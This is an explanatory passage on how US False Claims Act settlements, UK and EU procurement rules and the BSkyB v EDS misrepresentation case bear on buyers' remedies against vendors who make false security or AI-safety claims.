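Two settlements from 2025 concern software and computer security. In one, the Justice Department alleged that Illumina sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies while falsely claiming that their software met recognised security standards. Illumina paid $9.8 million, and the former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. In the department's view, the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, a buyer of AI would not have to wait for harm to occur before taking action over a vendor's false safety claims.

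In the other case, Georgia Tech paid $875,000. According to the government, the university had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 that didn't describe any system it would use for the work. An AI vendor could do the same by reporting results from a model it doesn't intend to supply. Both organisations settled without admitting liability, so neither case produced a ruling on the facts.

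The Act does little about claims too vague to prove false. The false statement must also have mattered to the government. In a 2016 case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the Supreme Court held that paying in full despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was unimportant. A buyer that finds errors and keeps paying without objection may therefore weaken its case.

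The UK and the EU have no close equivalent to the Act's combination of triple damages and whistleblower suits, but their procurement laws let authorities exclude a supplier that has given misleading information in a competition. Exclusion can cost a company more than losing any single contract. A buyer can also sue for misrepresentation, and in England a liability cap normally doesn't apply to fraud.

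The broadcaster BSkyB won a fraudulent misrepresentation case against the technology company EDS in 2010. EDS had been competing for a contract, initially worth about £48 million, to build a customer-management system. The judge found that a senior EDS employee had dishonestly told BSkyB that the company had properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract capped liability at £30 million, but the cap didn't apply to fraud, and EDS settled for £318 million. BSkyB was a private buyer that could afford to sue, and the judgment came more than nine years after it signed the contract.
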